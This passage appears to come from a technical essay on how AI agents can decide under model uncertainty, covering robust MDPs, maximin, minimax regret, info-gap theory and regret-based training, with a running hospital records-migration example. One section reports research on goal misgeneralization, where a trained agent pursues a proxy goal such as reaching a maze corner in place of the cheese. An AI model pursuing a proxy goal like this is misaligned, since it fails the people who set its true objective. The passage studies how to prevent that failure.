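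v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], summed over s′.

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities for each state and action lie in some set 𝒫(s, a). Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to apply maximin here. Their equation adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

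The agent can solve this equation by starting from any guess at v and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1 percent of its original size after 44 passes.

This equation assumes that the plausible set is *rectangular*, meaning that any plausible transition probabilities for one state and action can occur with any plausible ones for another. The calculation can then combine the worst parts of different models, as if an adversary picked the worst model again at each step.

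Suppose the hospital migrates its records in two steps and has two plausible models. In each model, a fault ruins one step half the time and the other step is safe. The models differ only in which step is at risk.

| | Step 1 fails | Step 2 fails | Migration succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-fault model | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Late-fault model | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Rectangular worst case | 50% | 50% | 25% |

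Both models give a 50 percent chance of success, and so does any weighted average of them. The robust Bellman equation gives 25 percent, because it takes the first step from one model and the second step from the other. Suppose success is worth 100, failure 0 and leaving the records alone 40. An agent that plans for the worse of the two actual models migrates the records, because the expected value is 50, but an agent that uses the rectangular set leaves them alone, because it calculates an expected value of 25. The gap widens on longer tasks. With ten steps and ten models, each with a 50 percent failure rate at a different step, every model still gives a 50 percent chance of success, but the rectangular worst case gives about 0.1 percent.

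Rectangular sets can also remove any reason to learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one model, the first action always leads to a reward of 1 and the second to nothing. The other model reverses these outcomes. If one model holds throughout, the agent can choose at random once and learn from the result which action to take from then on. With γ = 0.9 and a reward every second period, this plan guarantees about 4.29 out of a possible 4.74, while the best policy that ignores past results guarantees only 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that if the set is rectangular, closed and convex, some policy that ignores past results is optimal. In this example, making the set convex adds a model in which both actions succeed half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn under that model.

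### Less conservative sets

Researchers accept rectangularity mainly because it makes calculation practical. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as such problems grow. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that outside rectangular sets, agents also lose the Bellman equations that let them shrink the error in their value estimates with every pass.

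One alternative assumes that a few hidden factors drive all transitions. For example, the same three software faults might affect every batch of records, with a known mix for each batch. This set is narrower than a rectangular one, because a fault can't be severe in one batch and mild in another. But Grand-Clément shows that when rewards don't depend on the next state, the narrower set doesn't reduce pessimism about policies that ignore past results. Each such policy has the same worst-case value under the factor set as under the larger rectangular set built from it. When rewards do depend on the next state, calculating the worst-case value can be NP-hard even with a single factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes more generally that only rectangular sets allow step-by-step calculation in every problem, and that non-rectangular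 sets that allow it in some problems don't give a genuinely different assessment of policies.

A set called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", which Grand-Clément also covers, limits how many times the environment can depart from the agent's best estimate. Suppose the best estimate in the two-step migration is that both steps are safe, and the environment can depart from it once, by making one step fail half the time. Whichever step that is, the other is safe, so the migration has a 50 percent chance of success. The agent can calculate this chance step by step if it treats the number of departures left as part of the state.

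*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a set with one error budget for the whole model rather than one for each state and action. If the failure probabilities of the two steps can add up to at most 0.5, then in the worst case one step fails with probability 0.5 and the other never fails, so the chance of success is again 50 percent. According to the paper, extending its analysis to such sets may require an extra factor that depends on how far the set is from the nearest rectangular one.

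Both kinds of limit need evidence. A designer has to know that faults are rare enough for one departure to be a fair limit, or that errors in different parts of the model don't add up. If the same flawed documentation describes every step, the rectangular worst case may be closer to the truth.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin was the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until researchers saw how often it recommends unacceptable choices. His example is a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight there. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job and the worst outcome in Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. By the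 same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi calls it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely contingency, however small the probability one gives it.

This example is a strong objection to maximin over outcomes, but a weaker one to maximin over world models, which averages over chance within each model. Accident records give a good estimate of the risk of a crash, and every plausible model has to fit them. Suppose the New York job is worth 40, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000. If no plausible model puts the chance of a crash above one in ten million, the Chicago job is worth about 99.9 even under the worst plausible model, so an agent using maximin over models takes it.

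The objection is much stronger when the remote possibility is itself a model. If the hospital's agent gives model 3 a probability of one in a million but still counts it as plausible, it leaves the records alone, which forgoes about 60 points if the systems are compatible. Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had built a theory of justice on maximin. Rawls defended the rule only for special situations, in which people have no good basis for probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The hospital might meet the condition about probabilities, but it has a good deal to gain above its guaranteed 40. Harsanyi replies that maximin is reasonable only where its expected payoff is about as high as averaging's, but this won't persuade someone who has no probabilities for calculating an expected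 payoff.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* recounts an argument for such a person. Without data on frequencies or a real symmetry between the cases, any single prior is to some extent arbitrary, and it may be more rational to admit this than to pick a prior for the sake of consistency. Giving the models equal probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the agent divides up its models. With a probability of 1/3 each, "now" and "stages" tie at 53.3. If the agent splits model 1 into two versions with the same values and gives all four models equal probabilities, "now" wins. If it splits model 2 instead, "stages" wins. Maximin gives the same answer however the models are split. Hubin (1980) also rejects equal probabilities because they lead to contradictions, but points out that this doesn't make maximin reasonable, since there are other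 ways to choose under ignorance.

Maximin also ignores everything outside the worst case. Suppose the agent could leave the records alone and run a free check that raises the value to 45 under models 1 and 2 but does nothing under model 3. Maximin ranks running the check and not running it equally, even though running it dominates. Rawls preferred a version that breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst cases, then the third-worst, and so on. That version favors running the check, but it would still rank an action worth 41 under every model above one worth 40 under model 3 and a million under the others.

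### Where the plausible set ends

A worst-case agent judges each action by its lowest value under any model in its set and ignores models outside the set, so its choice can depend heavily on which models are included. Suppose the hospital's agent drops every model whose posterior is below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.04, it keeps all three models and leaves the records alone. With a cut-off of 0.10, it drops model 3 and picks "stages", whose worst value is 65, compared with 60 for "now". With a cut-off of 0.20, only model 1 remains and the agent migrates now. Changing the cut-off alone can lead to any of the three actions, so someone who objects to choosing a prior has to explain why choosing a cut-off is better.

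Defenders can answer that a cut-off sometimes has a clear meaning. Suppose the agent uses data to build its set of plausible models, with a method that includes the true model at least 95 percent of the time. Its maximin policy will then achieve at least its worst-case value over that set at least 95 percent of the time, a result that Grand-Clément leaves as an exercise. Designers can choose that confidence level as they would in any other safety test. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, described later, sets its boundary by total posterior probability. But the statistical guarantee needs data that distinguish the models. For untried actions, the width of the set depends on the designer's judgement.

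A softer boundary avoids the sudden jumps. Under *variational preferences*, the agent considers every distribution, adds a penalty c(P) to the expected value under each one, and takes the minimum. The penalty is larger for distributions the agent takes less seriously. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* presents this rule as a generalization of Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Suppose model 2 stays at 0.15 and the penalty is 500(p − 0.05)², where p is the probability of the hidden fault. The lowest score for "now" is then 84, at p = 0.15, and the lowest for "stages" is about 69. Small changes in the penalty produce small changes in the scores, but a designer still has to justify 500. Info-gap theory, which critics classify as a form of maximin, instead measures how large the set can grow before an action fails.

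### Plans the agent later abandons

A worst-case agent may make a plan, receive information it fully expected, and then want to change the plan. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. The urn player refused free information to avoid it, but it can also arise when the agent learns only where it is.

The following case adapts an example from Grand-Clément. A coin toss will send the hospital's agent to a north or a south clinic. Both use the same software, and an unknown fraction p of their records, anywhere from none to all, contains a fault. At the north clinic, the agent's best action is worth 100(1 − p). At the south clinic, the agent can do nothing, which is worth 0, or install a repair tool, which is worth 100(2p − 1) because it helps if faults are common and does harm if they are rare.

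Before the toss, the agent's best plan is to install the tool with probability 1/2 if the coin sends the agent to the south clinic. The plan has an expected value of 25 whatever p is, because the tool does well at the south clinic in exactly the cases where the agent does badly at the north clinic. If the agent never installs the tool, or always does, it can guarantee only 0. Once the agent is at the south clinic, though, the north clinic no longer matters. Installing the tool with probability 1/2 could now be worth as little as −50, while doing nothing guarantees 0, so the agent abandons its plan. If it foresees this before the toss, it can't count on the 25 points.

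An averaging agent never has this problem. A worst-case agent can avoid it by using a rectangular set, in which the two clinics may have different values of p. Grand-Clément proves that when such a set is closed and convex, a single policy is best from every starting point, so the agent has no reason to change its plan when it learns where it starts. But that agent never plans to install the tool, and its guarantee is 0 from the beginning. It stays consistent by treating a shared cause as two separate dangers. The same treatment turned a 50 percent chance of success into 25 percent in the two-step migration.

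Another remedy is to make the agent keep to its original plan. This is easier for a designer, who can fix a program's whole policy before it runs, than for a person who has to resist temptation. But the designer then has to find a plan that covers every possible history under a non-rectangular set, which can be NP-hard. Infra-Bayesian updating, described later, instead changes how the agent updates so that the original plan still looks best after the information arrives.

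## Limiting regret

Under maximin, the hospital's agent leaves the records alone, which forgoes 60 points if the two systems are compatible. *Minimax regret* takes such losses into account. The *regret* of an action a under a world model m is how far it falls short of the best available action under that model, max V(b, m) − V(a, m), where the maximum is over all available actions b. The agent finds each action's largest regret across the plausible models, then takes the action for which it is smallest. Savage proposed the rule in 1951 in a review of Wald's book, and electricity planners use it under the name least-worst regret.

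In the hospital example, the best available values are 100 under model 1, 65 under model 2 and 40 under model 3. Subtracting each action's values from these gives its regrets:

| Action | Model 1: compatible | Model 2: minor clashes | Model 3: hidden fault | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate now | 0 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Migrate in stages | 25 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Leave alone | 60 | 25 | 0 | 60 |

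The agent migrates in stages. If one of the three models is true, the expected value of this choice is at most 25 points below that of the best choice under that model.

The rule differs from averaging only because it uses each action's largest regret. An agent that minimized expected regret under the posterior would choose the same action as one that maximized expected value. The expected regrets are 2.75 for "now", 21 for "stages" and 51.75 for "leave alone". Each action's expected regret and expected value add up to 91.75, the value the agent could expect if it learned the true model before choosing, so the action with the highest expected value has the lowest expected regret.

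Halpern and Leung describe a version for an agent with a credal set in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013). The agent computes each action's expected regret under every distribution in the set and takes the largest. If the probability of a hidden fault is between 0.01 and 0.20, the largest expected regret is 8.75 for "now" and 21.2 for "stages", so the agent migrates now. If a failed migration is worth −1000, the largest expected regret for "now" rises to 208.75 and the agent migrates in stages. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule makes the same two choices.

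### Models under which nothing helps

Suppose the agent adds a fourth model, in which an attack disables all the hospital's systems this week and every action is worth −10. All the regrets under this model are 0, so an agent using minimax regret still migrates in stages. For a maximin agent, every action now has a lowest value of −10, so it has no preference among them. If migrating now were worth −9 under the fourth model, because the new system is slightly easier to repair, the maximin agent would migrate now to gain one point if the attack happens. The minimax regret agent would still migrate in stages, because the largest regrets would stay at 40, 25 and 60.

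Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe a firm that can make an item for 1 and sell it to a single customer who will pay up to 4. The firm must choose a whole-number price without knowing what its one rival will charge. If the rival charges 0 or 1, the firm can't make a profit at any price, so maximin ranks prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally. Under minimax regret, the firm charges 3, which never earns more than half a unit less than the best price would have.

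Savage, who called maximin "ultrapessimistic," made the related complaint that in some problems no amount of evidence changes what it recommends. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, applies this to medical trials. Suppose an old treatment cures 40 percent of patients and a new one cures an unknown percentage. Keeping the old treatment guarantees 40 percent. A policy of switching after good enough trial results guarantees slightly less, because a new treatment that cures only 39 percent could produce those results by luck. Maximin therefore keeps the old treatment even if the new one cures all 1,000 patients in a trial.

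Choices made by minimax regret do depend on trial results. When there are two options, a policy's expected regret is the probability that it picks the worse one multiplied by how much worse that option is. A large difference between treatments is easy to detect, and picking the worse treatment does little harm when the difference is small. Manski reports that in common trials with balanced designs, minimax regret comes close to picking whichever treatment did better on average.

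### How a rejected option changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent can also restore last night's backup. This is worth 90 under model 3, because the backup predates the fault, and 0 under the other two models, because it throws away a day's bookings for nothing. The best available value under model 3 rises from 40 to 90, which changes the regrets:

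| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate now | 0 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Migrate in stages | 25 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave alone | 60 | 25 | 50 | 60 |
| Restore backup | 100 | 65 | 0 | 100 |

The agent rejects restoring the backup because that option has the largest regret. But its choice changes from "stages" to "leave alone", although it has learned nothing new about the records.

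Minimax regret violates an axiom called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which a preference between two actions doesn't depend on which other actions are available. Averaging and maximin obey it because they score each action by its own values alone. Manski quotes the statistician Herman Chernoff, who in 1954 called the violation a "very serious" objection to minimax regret.

The example looks worse when the agent compares the actions two at a time, because it would then reject "leave alone", its choice from all four options, in favour of any of the other three. If "leave alone" and "now" were the only options, their largest regrets would be 60 and 40, so the agent would migrate now. The largest regrets would be 35 for "leave alone" and 20 for "stages" if those were the only options, and 50 for "leave alone" and 40 for restoring the backup if the choice were between those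 two.

The original choice of "stages" also depends on a rejected option. If the agent couldn't leave the records alone, the largest regrets would be 20 for "now" and 25 for "stages", and it would migrate now. Suppose it plans on Monday to migrate in stages, and on Tuesday the licence for the old system runs out, as everyone expected, so it can no longer leave the records alone. If it recalculates using only the remaining options, it abandons the plan. It could avoid this by still measuring regret against Monday's options, but then it has to keep track of options it no longer has. New data can also lead an agent to abandon its plans. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret that stays consistent as data arrive, but this version still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

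The extra option made the agent more cautious in the backup example, but an extra option can also make an agent less cautious. Halpern and Leung describe a robot that fell down the stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes and broke either one or ten of them. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten.

| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
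| Go back for new cakes | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Stop and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot stops to check. Adding a gamble that gains 20,000 if there is one broken cake and loses 20,000 if there are ten changes the largest regrets to 10,000 for continuing, 14,999 for checking and 20,000 for each of the other options. The robot rejects the gamble but now continues without checking.

Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. For instance, a vendor who wanted the hospital to migrate now could offer a deluxe package worth 200 under model 1 and −100 under the other two. The agent would reject the package, whose largest regret is 165, but it would choose "now" over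 "stages" because their largest regrets would be 100 and 125. An AI agent that lists its own options has a similar problem if it sometimes includes far-fetched plans with overestimated payoffs.

However, a new option changes the regrets of existing options only if it beats all of them under at least one model. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option leads people to favor the original.

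### What each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag restate his axioms with some changes. Averaging, maximin and minimax regret all give complete and transitive rankings, prefer an action that is better under every model, change continuously with the payoffs, and never penalize a lottery between two equally good actions. The rules differ on four other axioms:

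- **Irrelevant alternatives.** Adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others.
- **Independence.** As before, mixing every action with the same third one doesn't change the ranking.
- **Symmetry.** Relabelling the models makes no difference, so the agent treats no model as more likely than another.
- **Duplication.** Splitting a model into two with identical payoffs makes no difference.

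Maximin violates independence. Suppose the agent's choice takes effect only if a fair coin lands heads, and the hospital's director restores the backup if it lands tails. Each action's value is then halfway between its original value and the backup's. The lowest values become 30 for "now", 32.5 for "stages" and 20 for "leave alone", so a maximin agent switches from "leave alone" to "stages", even though its choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails. The coin halves every regret, so an agent using minimax regret still migrates in stages, although it would change its choice if it could choose the backup itself.

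| Rule | Irrelevant alternatives | Independence | Symmetry | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, unequal probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent splits the probability too |
| Averaging, equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule can satisfy all four axioms (symmetry, duplication, irrelevant alternatives and independence) together with the shared ones. Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is the only rule that satisfies them all if independence is replaced with Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker form. Minimax regret is the only one that does if independence is kept in full and irrelevant alternatives is weakened to cover only new options that are never the sole best under any model. Stoye (2011), in *Statistical decisions under ambiguity*, also finds that independence is the axiom that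 selects minimax regret over maximin.

A defender of averaging can reply that symmetry is a reasonable axiom only for an agent with no idea which model is more likely. The hospital's agent assigns a posterior of 0.80 to one model and 0.05 to another, and if those probabilities rest on evidence, it has good reason to reject symmetry. The axioms are most relevant to an agent that can't justify any such probabilities.

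Puppe and Schlag also show that their results require the possible payoffs under different models to overlap. If every payoff under a model of general collapse is below every payoff under the other models, an agent can ignore that model and still satisfy all the axioms they use to single out maximin. Those axioms therefore don't require a worst-case agent to choose solely by its payoffs under such a model.

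### Manski's defence

Manski has recommended minimax regret for many years, especially for choosing medical treatments. He argues that an action with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whichever model is true, and that the maximum regret measures how much the agent could lose by not knowing which model is true. He also denies that obeying the axiom about irrelevant alternatives is a virtue in itself. He thinks violating it matters only if doing so lowers welfare, and he points out that minimax regret doesn't lead to a dominated choice. If it selects a single action, that action is undominated, and if several tie, at least one of them is generally undominated.

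This shows that the rule isn't wasteful, but the test is weak. All four actions in the backup example are undominated, so an agent that chose among them at random would pass too. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that axioms of this kind can't be judged without considering the context of the decision. Here, the context gives a hospital that wants to limit missed opportunities a reason to care whether the backup is available, because staging the migration then gives up 70 points under model 3 instead of 20. However, patients fare exactly as well under a staged migration whether or not the agent could have restored the backup.

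Chernoff's objection isn't decisive either. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, describes a closely related axiom as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. But it also reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that, under some regularity conditions, a rule satisfying this axiom and three others can depend only on each action's best and worst results. Such a rule couldn't distinguish an action worth 100 under nine models and 0 under the tenth from an action worth 0 under nine and 100 under the tenth. Minimax regret could distinguish them if other options were good under some of the models and poor under others.

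*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the idea to machine learning. Developers usually test a predictor on data it hasn't seen, but this measures its accuracy for one training sample and one test population. Dominitz and Manski would instead calculate its expected error across every sample it might have trained on and every population it might have to predict, and they favour maximum regret as the measure. Their approach has the advantage of making developers say how the future might differ from the past.

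With complete data, the resulting predictions are unsurprising. Suppose an agent uses a random sample of N records to predict the proportion of all records that are faulty, and its loss is the squared error. The minimax regret prediction is (μ√N + ½) / (√N + 1), where μ is the proportion of the sample that is faulty. If 20 percent of the sample is faulty, the prediction is 22.7 percent with 100 records and 20.3 percent with 10,000.

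Missing data make a much bigger difference. Dominitz and Manski's 2026 paper on superintelligence discusses a poll from May 2024 in which 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about non-respondents, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Leaving aside sampling error, the minimax regret prediction is the midpoint, about 50 percent, which could be wrong by 49 points, while the usual prediction of 54.4 percent could be wrong by 54. If we assume that support among non-respondents was within 10 points of support among respondents, the midpoint is again 54.4 percent, with a possible error of about 10 points. Here, the assumption about which values are plausible matters far more than the choice of rule.

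Dominitz and Manski found that machine learning research mostly assumes that missing cases resemble the observed ones. They found none that used weaker assumptions leading to a range of answers. They don't claim that minimax regret is a more intelligent rule than averaging or maximin, or that AI agents should adopt it. Minimax regret rules are also hard to calculate. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that exact rules are known for very few problems and offers a way to approximate others.

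### Training agents to have low regret

Designers can also use regret to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises in many environments and adjusts its behaviour, or policy, to earn more reward. Designers normally draw the environments from a fixed distribution and train for the highest average reward. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed an alternative called unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary chooses the environments.

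In the PAIRED method, an adversary builds environments for two agents. It is trained to maximize the gap between the second agent's score and the first's, which estimates the first agent's regret. An adversary trained only to minimize the first agent's score could build mazes with no way out, which would teach the agent nothing. PAIRED gives no reward for such a maze because both agents score zero in it. It rewards the adversary for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot.

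Dennis and colleagues wanted agents to learn faster and cope with unfamiliar environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for finding cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, a *proxy goal*, rather than to the cheese. Developers may not notice until the cheese is somewhere else.

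Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze *distinguishing* if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C. In a non-distinguishing maze, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal. A proportion α of the training mazes are distinguishing, as are a larger proportion β of the mazes the agent faces after training. All the other mazes are non-distinguishing. Total reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1.

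Their first theorem concerns training that comes within ε of the highest possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this standard, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in later use, and falls short on the true goal by more than βC. It meets the training standard because it loses nothing in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss is at most α. Suppose one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing, ε is 0.01, C is 0.5 and every later maze is distinguishing. The policy is then within 0.001 of perfect in training and more than 0.5 short of perfect afterwards. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

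By the second theorem, a policy trained to within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret gets within ε of the best possible reward in later use, whatever the proportion of distinguishing mazes. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy is perfect in every maze and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. The trained policy therefore has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and so in any mixture of mazes.

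These results don't show that averaging itself produces the wrong goal. With ε at zero, a policy that maximized average reward would have to act correctly even in the rare mazes. But real training is approximate, and a failure in one maze in a thousand barely affects the average, though it can determine the maximum regret. Coming within 0.01 of perfect in every maze is also much harder than doing so on average.

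The hospital's agent can't see which model it is in, and without lotteries it can't get its maximum regret below 25. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents with only partial information, but the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no fixed policy can avoid. The low-regret guarantee is therefore weaker for agents that don't know which world model is true than for agents that can recognize their situation but have learned the wrong response to it.

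### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze on 15 × 15 grids. They varied the proportion of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with training sets containing none or only distinguishing mazes as comparisons. They then measured each policy's average reward in 256 distinguishing mazes. Ordinary training, which drew mazes from a fixed mix, needed many distinguishing examples before it produced the right goal:

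| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing mazes ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The third task is harder because the mouse needs a key for each chest. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collected every key wasted time.

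The team compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. The first, called PLR⊥, stores mazes in which the mouse's estimated regret was high and trains on them again. The second, ACCEL, also randomly edits stored mazes to produce similar ones. With cheese in the corner, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1 percent of the mazes were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The adversary usually chose distinguishing mazes far more often than they appeared in the original mix, as the theory predicts.

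The accuracy of the regret estimates mattered a great deal. Calculating regret requires the best possible score in a maze. In one set of experiments, the researchers computed this score exactly with a graph algorithm, and ACCEL did very well in all three kinds of maze, even with 1 distinguishing maze in 100,000. In the other set, the adversary instead used the highest score the mouse had achieved in that maze, which is closer to what developers could do in practice.

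With these cruder estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The mouse rarely earned a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much the mouse could improve there and chose those mazes too rarely. The underestimate is hard to correct because it comes from the mouse's own failure. The same could happen to an AI agent on any task where nobody knows what good performance looks like.

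Regret-based training also failed when distinguishing mazes were too rare for the adversary to find. PLR⊥ can only replay mazes that have come up at least once, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits didn't turn ordinary mazes into distinguishing ones. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL learned the right goal even though the original mix had no distinguishing mazes. The adversary therefore needs a way to reach the situations that matter. It also needs a correct reward there, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases.

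An appendix to the paper shows that training for the highest worst-case reward can also leave the proxy goal in place if even the best policy does poorly in some situations. In a set of three mazes, for example, the cheese might be in the corner of the first, in the middle of the second and behind a solid wall in the third. Every policy scores 0 in the third maze, so a mouse that always goes to the corner has the same worst-case score as one that looks for the cheese. But the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in the second maze, while the cheese-seeking mouse has no regret in any maze. Like the attack on the hospital's systems, the unsolvable maze prevents maximin from ranking the options.

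### Low regret and serious harm

Minimax regret disregards hopeless models because it compares each action with the best one available, so an action with low regret can still lead to harm. Suppose the old system is about to fail and the hospital will miss operations under every plausible model. Under one of them, migrating now leads to 42 missed operations, migrating in stages to 41, and leaving the records alone to 40. If regret counts missed operations, no action has a regret above 2 under this model, although at least 40 patients miss an operation. If the agent could avoid most of these losses by calling in staff to run the schedule on paper, the regrets of the other three actions would rise sharply, but only if the agent had that option on its list.

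Traps can create a further problem for an agent that learns as it goes, because it may have to risk entering one to find out where they are (discussed later, with agents that defer to a mentor). Even in the original example, a staged migration is worth only 20 under model 3, half of what the hospital could have kept by doing nothing. If the hospital needs a value of at least 30 to operate safely, it can't tell from a largest regret of 25 whether an action meets that requirement.

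## Tolerating the most error: info-gap theory and its critics

A decision maker sometimes knows what result it needs better than it knows any probabilities. The hospital might need a value of at least 45 to keep its operating theatres running, and care much less about whether it gets 60 or 90. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that meets such a requirement instead of looking for the best one. But several actions may meet the requirement if the agent's best estimate is right, and perhaps none would meet it under every plausible model. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed *info-gap theory* for this situation. It recommends the action that tolerates the largest error in the estimate while still meeting the requirement. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the disparity between what a decision maker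 knows and what it would need to know to decide reliably.

An info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate of whatever is uncertain. Around this estimate, the analyst defines a family of sets U(h). At h = 0, the set contains only the estimate, and as h grows, the set takes in possibilities further away without dropping any. The analyst also states a required level of performance r, and needs a model that gives the value V(a, u) of each action a for each possibility u. The *robustness* of an action is the largest h at which even the worst possibility in U(h) still meets the requirement:

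ĥ(a, r) = max { h ≥ 0 : min V(a, u) ≥ r }, where the minimum is over every u in U(h).

*Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the example of an electric switch with stiffness K that moves by F/K under a force F. The engineer has an estimate of K and a rough error s, but doesn't know how large the error could be. With Ben-Haim's numbers, the estimate predicts a movement of 3. The stiffness can exceed the estimate by up to half of s if the engineer needs a movement of 2, and by up to twice s if a movement of 1 is enough.

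For the hospital's agent, the estimate is the posterior, and one way to measure error is to ask how much of the posterior is worthless. Let U(h) contain every distribution the agent can get by replacing a share h of the posterior with any distribution at all over the three models. The worst replacement for either kind of migration puts the whole share on model 3, the hidden fault. The lowest expected values are then:

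- 89(1 − h) for "now"
- 70.75 − 50.75h for "stages"
- 40 for "leave alone"

Setting each of these equal to the requirement gives the share of the posterior that can be wrong before the action fails.

| Required value | Now | Stages | Leave alone | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | Fails at once | Fails at once | Now |
| 60 | 33% | 21% | Fails at once | Now |
| 45 | 49% | 51% | Fails at once | Stages |
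| 40 | 55% | 61% | Cannot fail | Leave alone |

"Now" tolerates the most error if the agent requires more than about 46.5, and "stages" tolerates the most if the agent requires between 40 and 46.5. If the agent requires 40 or less, "leave alone" meets the requirement whatever the probabilities are.

Ben-Haim points out two features of every robustness calculation. An action has no robustness if the agent requires the full value that the estimate predicts, so "now" can't tolerate any error if the agent requires 89. The agent gains robustness only by accepting less. For each additional 10 percent of the posterior that may be wrong, "now" loses 8.9 points and "stages" loses about 5.1, which is why "stages" becomes more robust than "now" when the agent requires less.

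### What the requirement decides

A designer who sets a high requirement in the hope of getting a safe agent could get a reckless one. If the hospital raises its requirement from 40 to 60, leaving the records alone is no longer good enough. Either kind of migration could still deliver 60, but the agent migrates all the records at once because "now" tolerates more error than "stages" at that requirement.

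Ben-Haim describes the general case as an innovation dilemma, a choice between a familiar option and one that looks better but is more uncertain. He compares two hypothetical ways of supervising nuclear weapons. One relies mainly on human observation and decisions. The other relies heavily on automated sensors and artificial intelligence. It is expected to be better in safety and operability, but people know less about how it could go wrong. If the current system meets the requirements by a wide margin, Ben-Haim would keep it. If it barely meets them, a small error could make it inadequate, and the new system may be the more robust choice.

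The requirement therefore affects the agent's decision much as a prior affects an averaging agent's. The vendor and the records staff disagree about whether the chance of a hidden fault is 0.01 or 0.20, but they would hardly disagree about this choice. If the agent uses the staff's estimate instead of its own, the requirement at which "now" and "stages" tie moves only from about 46.5 to 47.0. But a manager who wants to migrate now can ask for a value of 50, and one who wants to leave the records alone can settle for 40. The change at 40 is also abrupt, since "leave alone" can't fail at a requirement of 40 but fails at 40.1 even if the posterior is exactly right.

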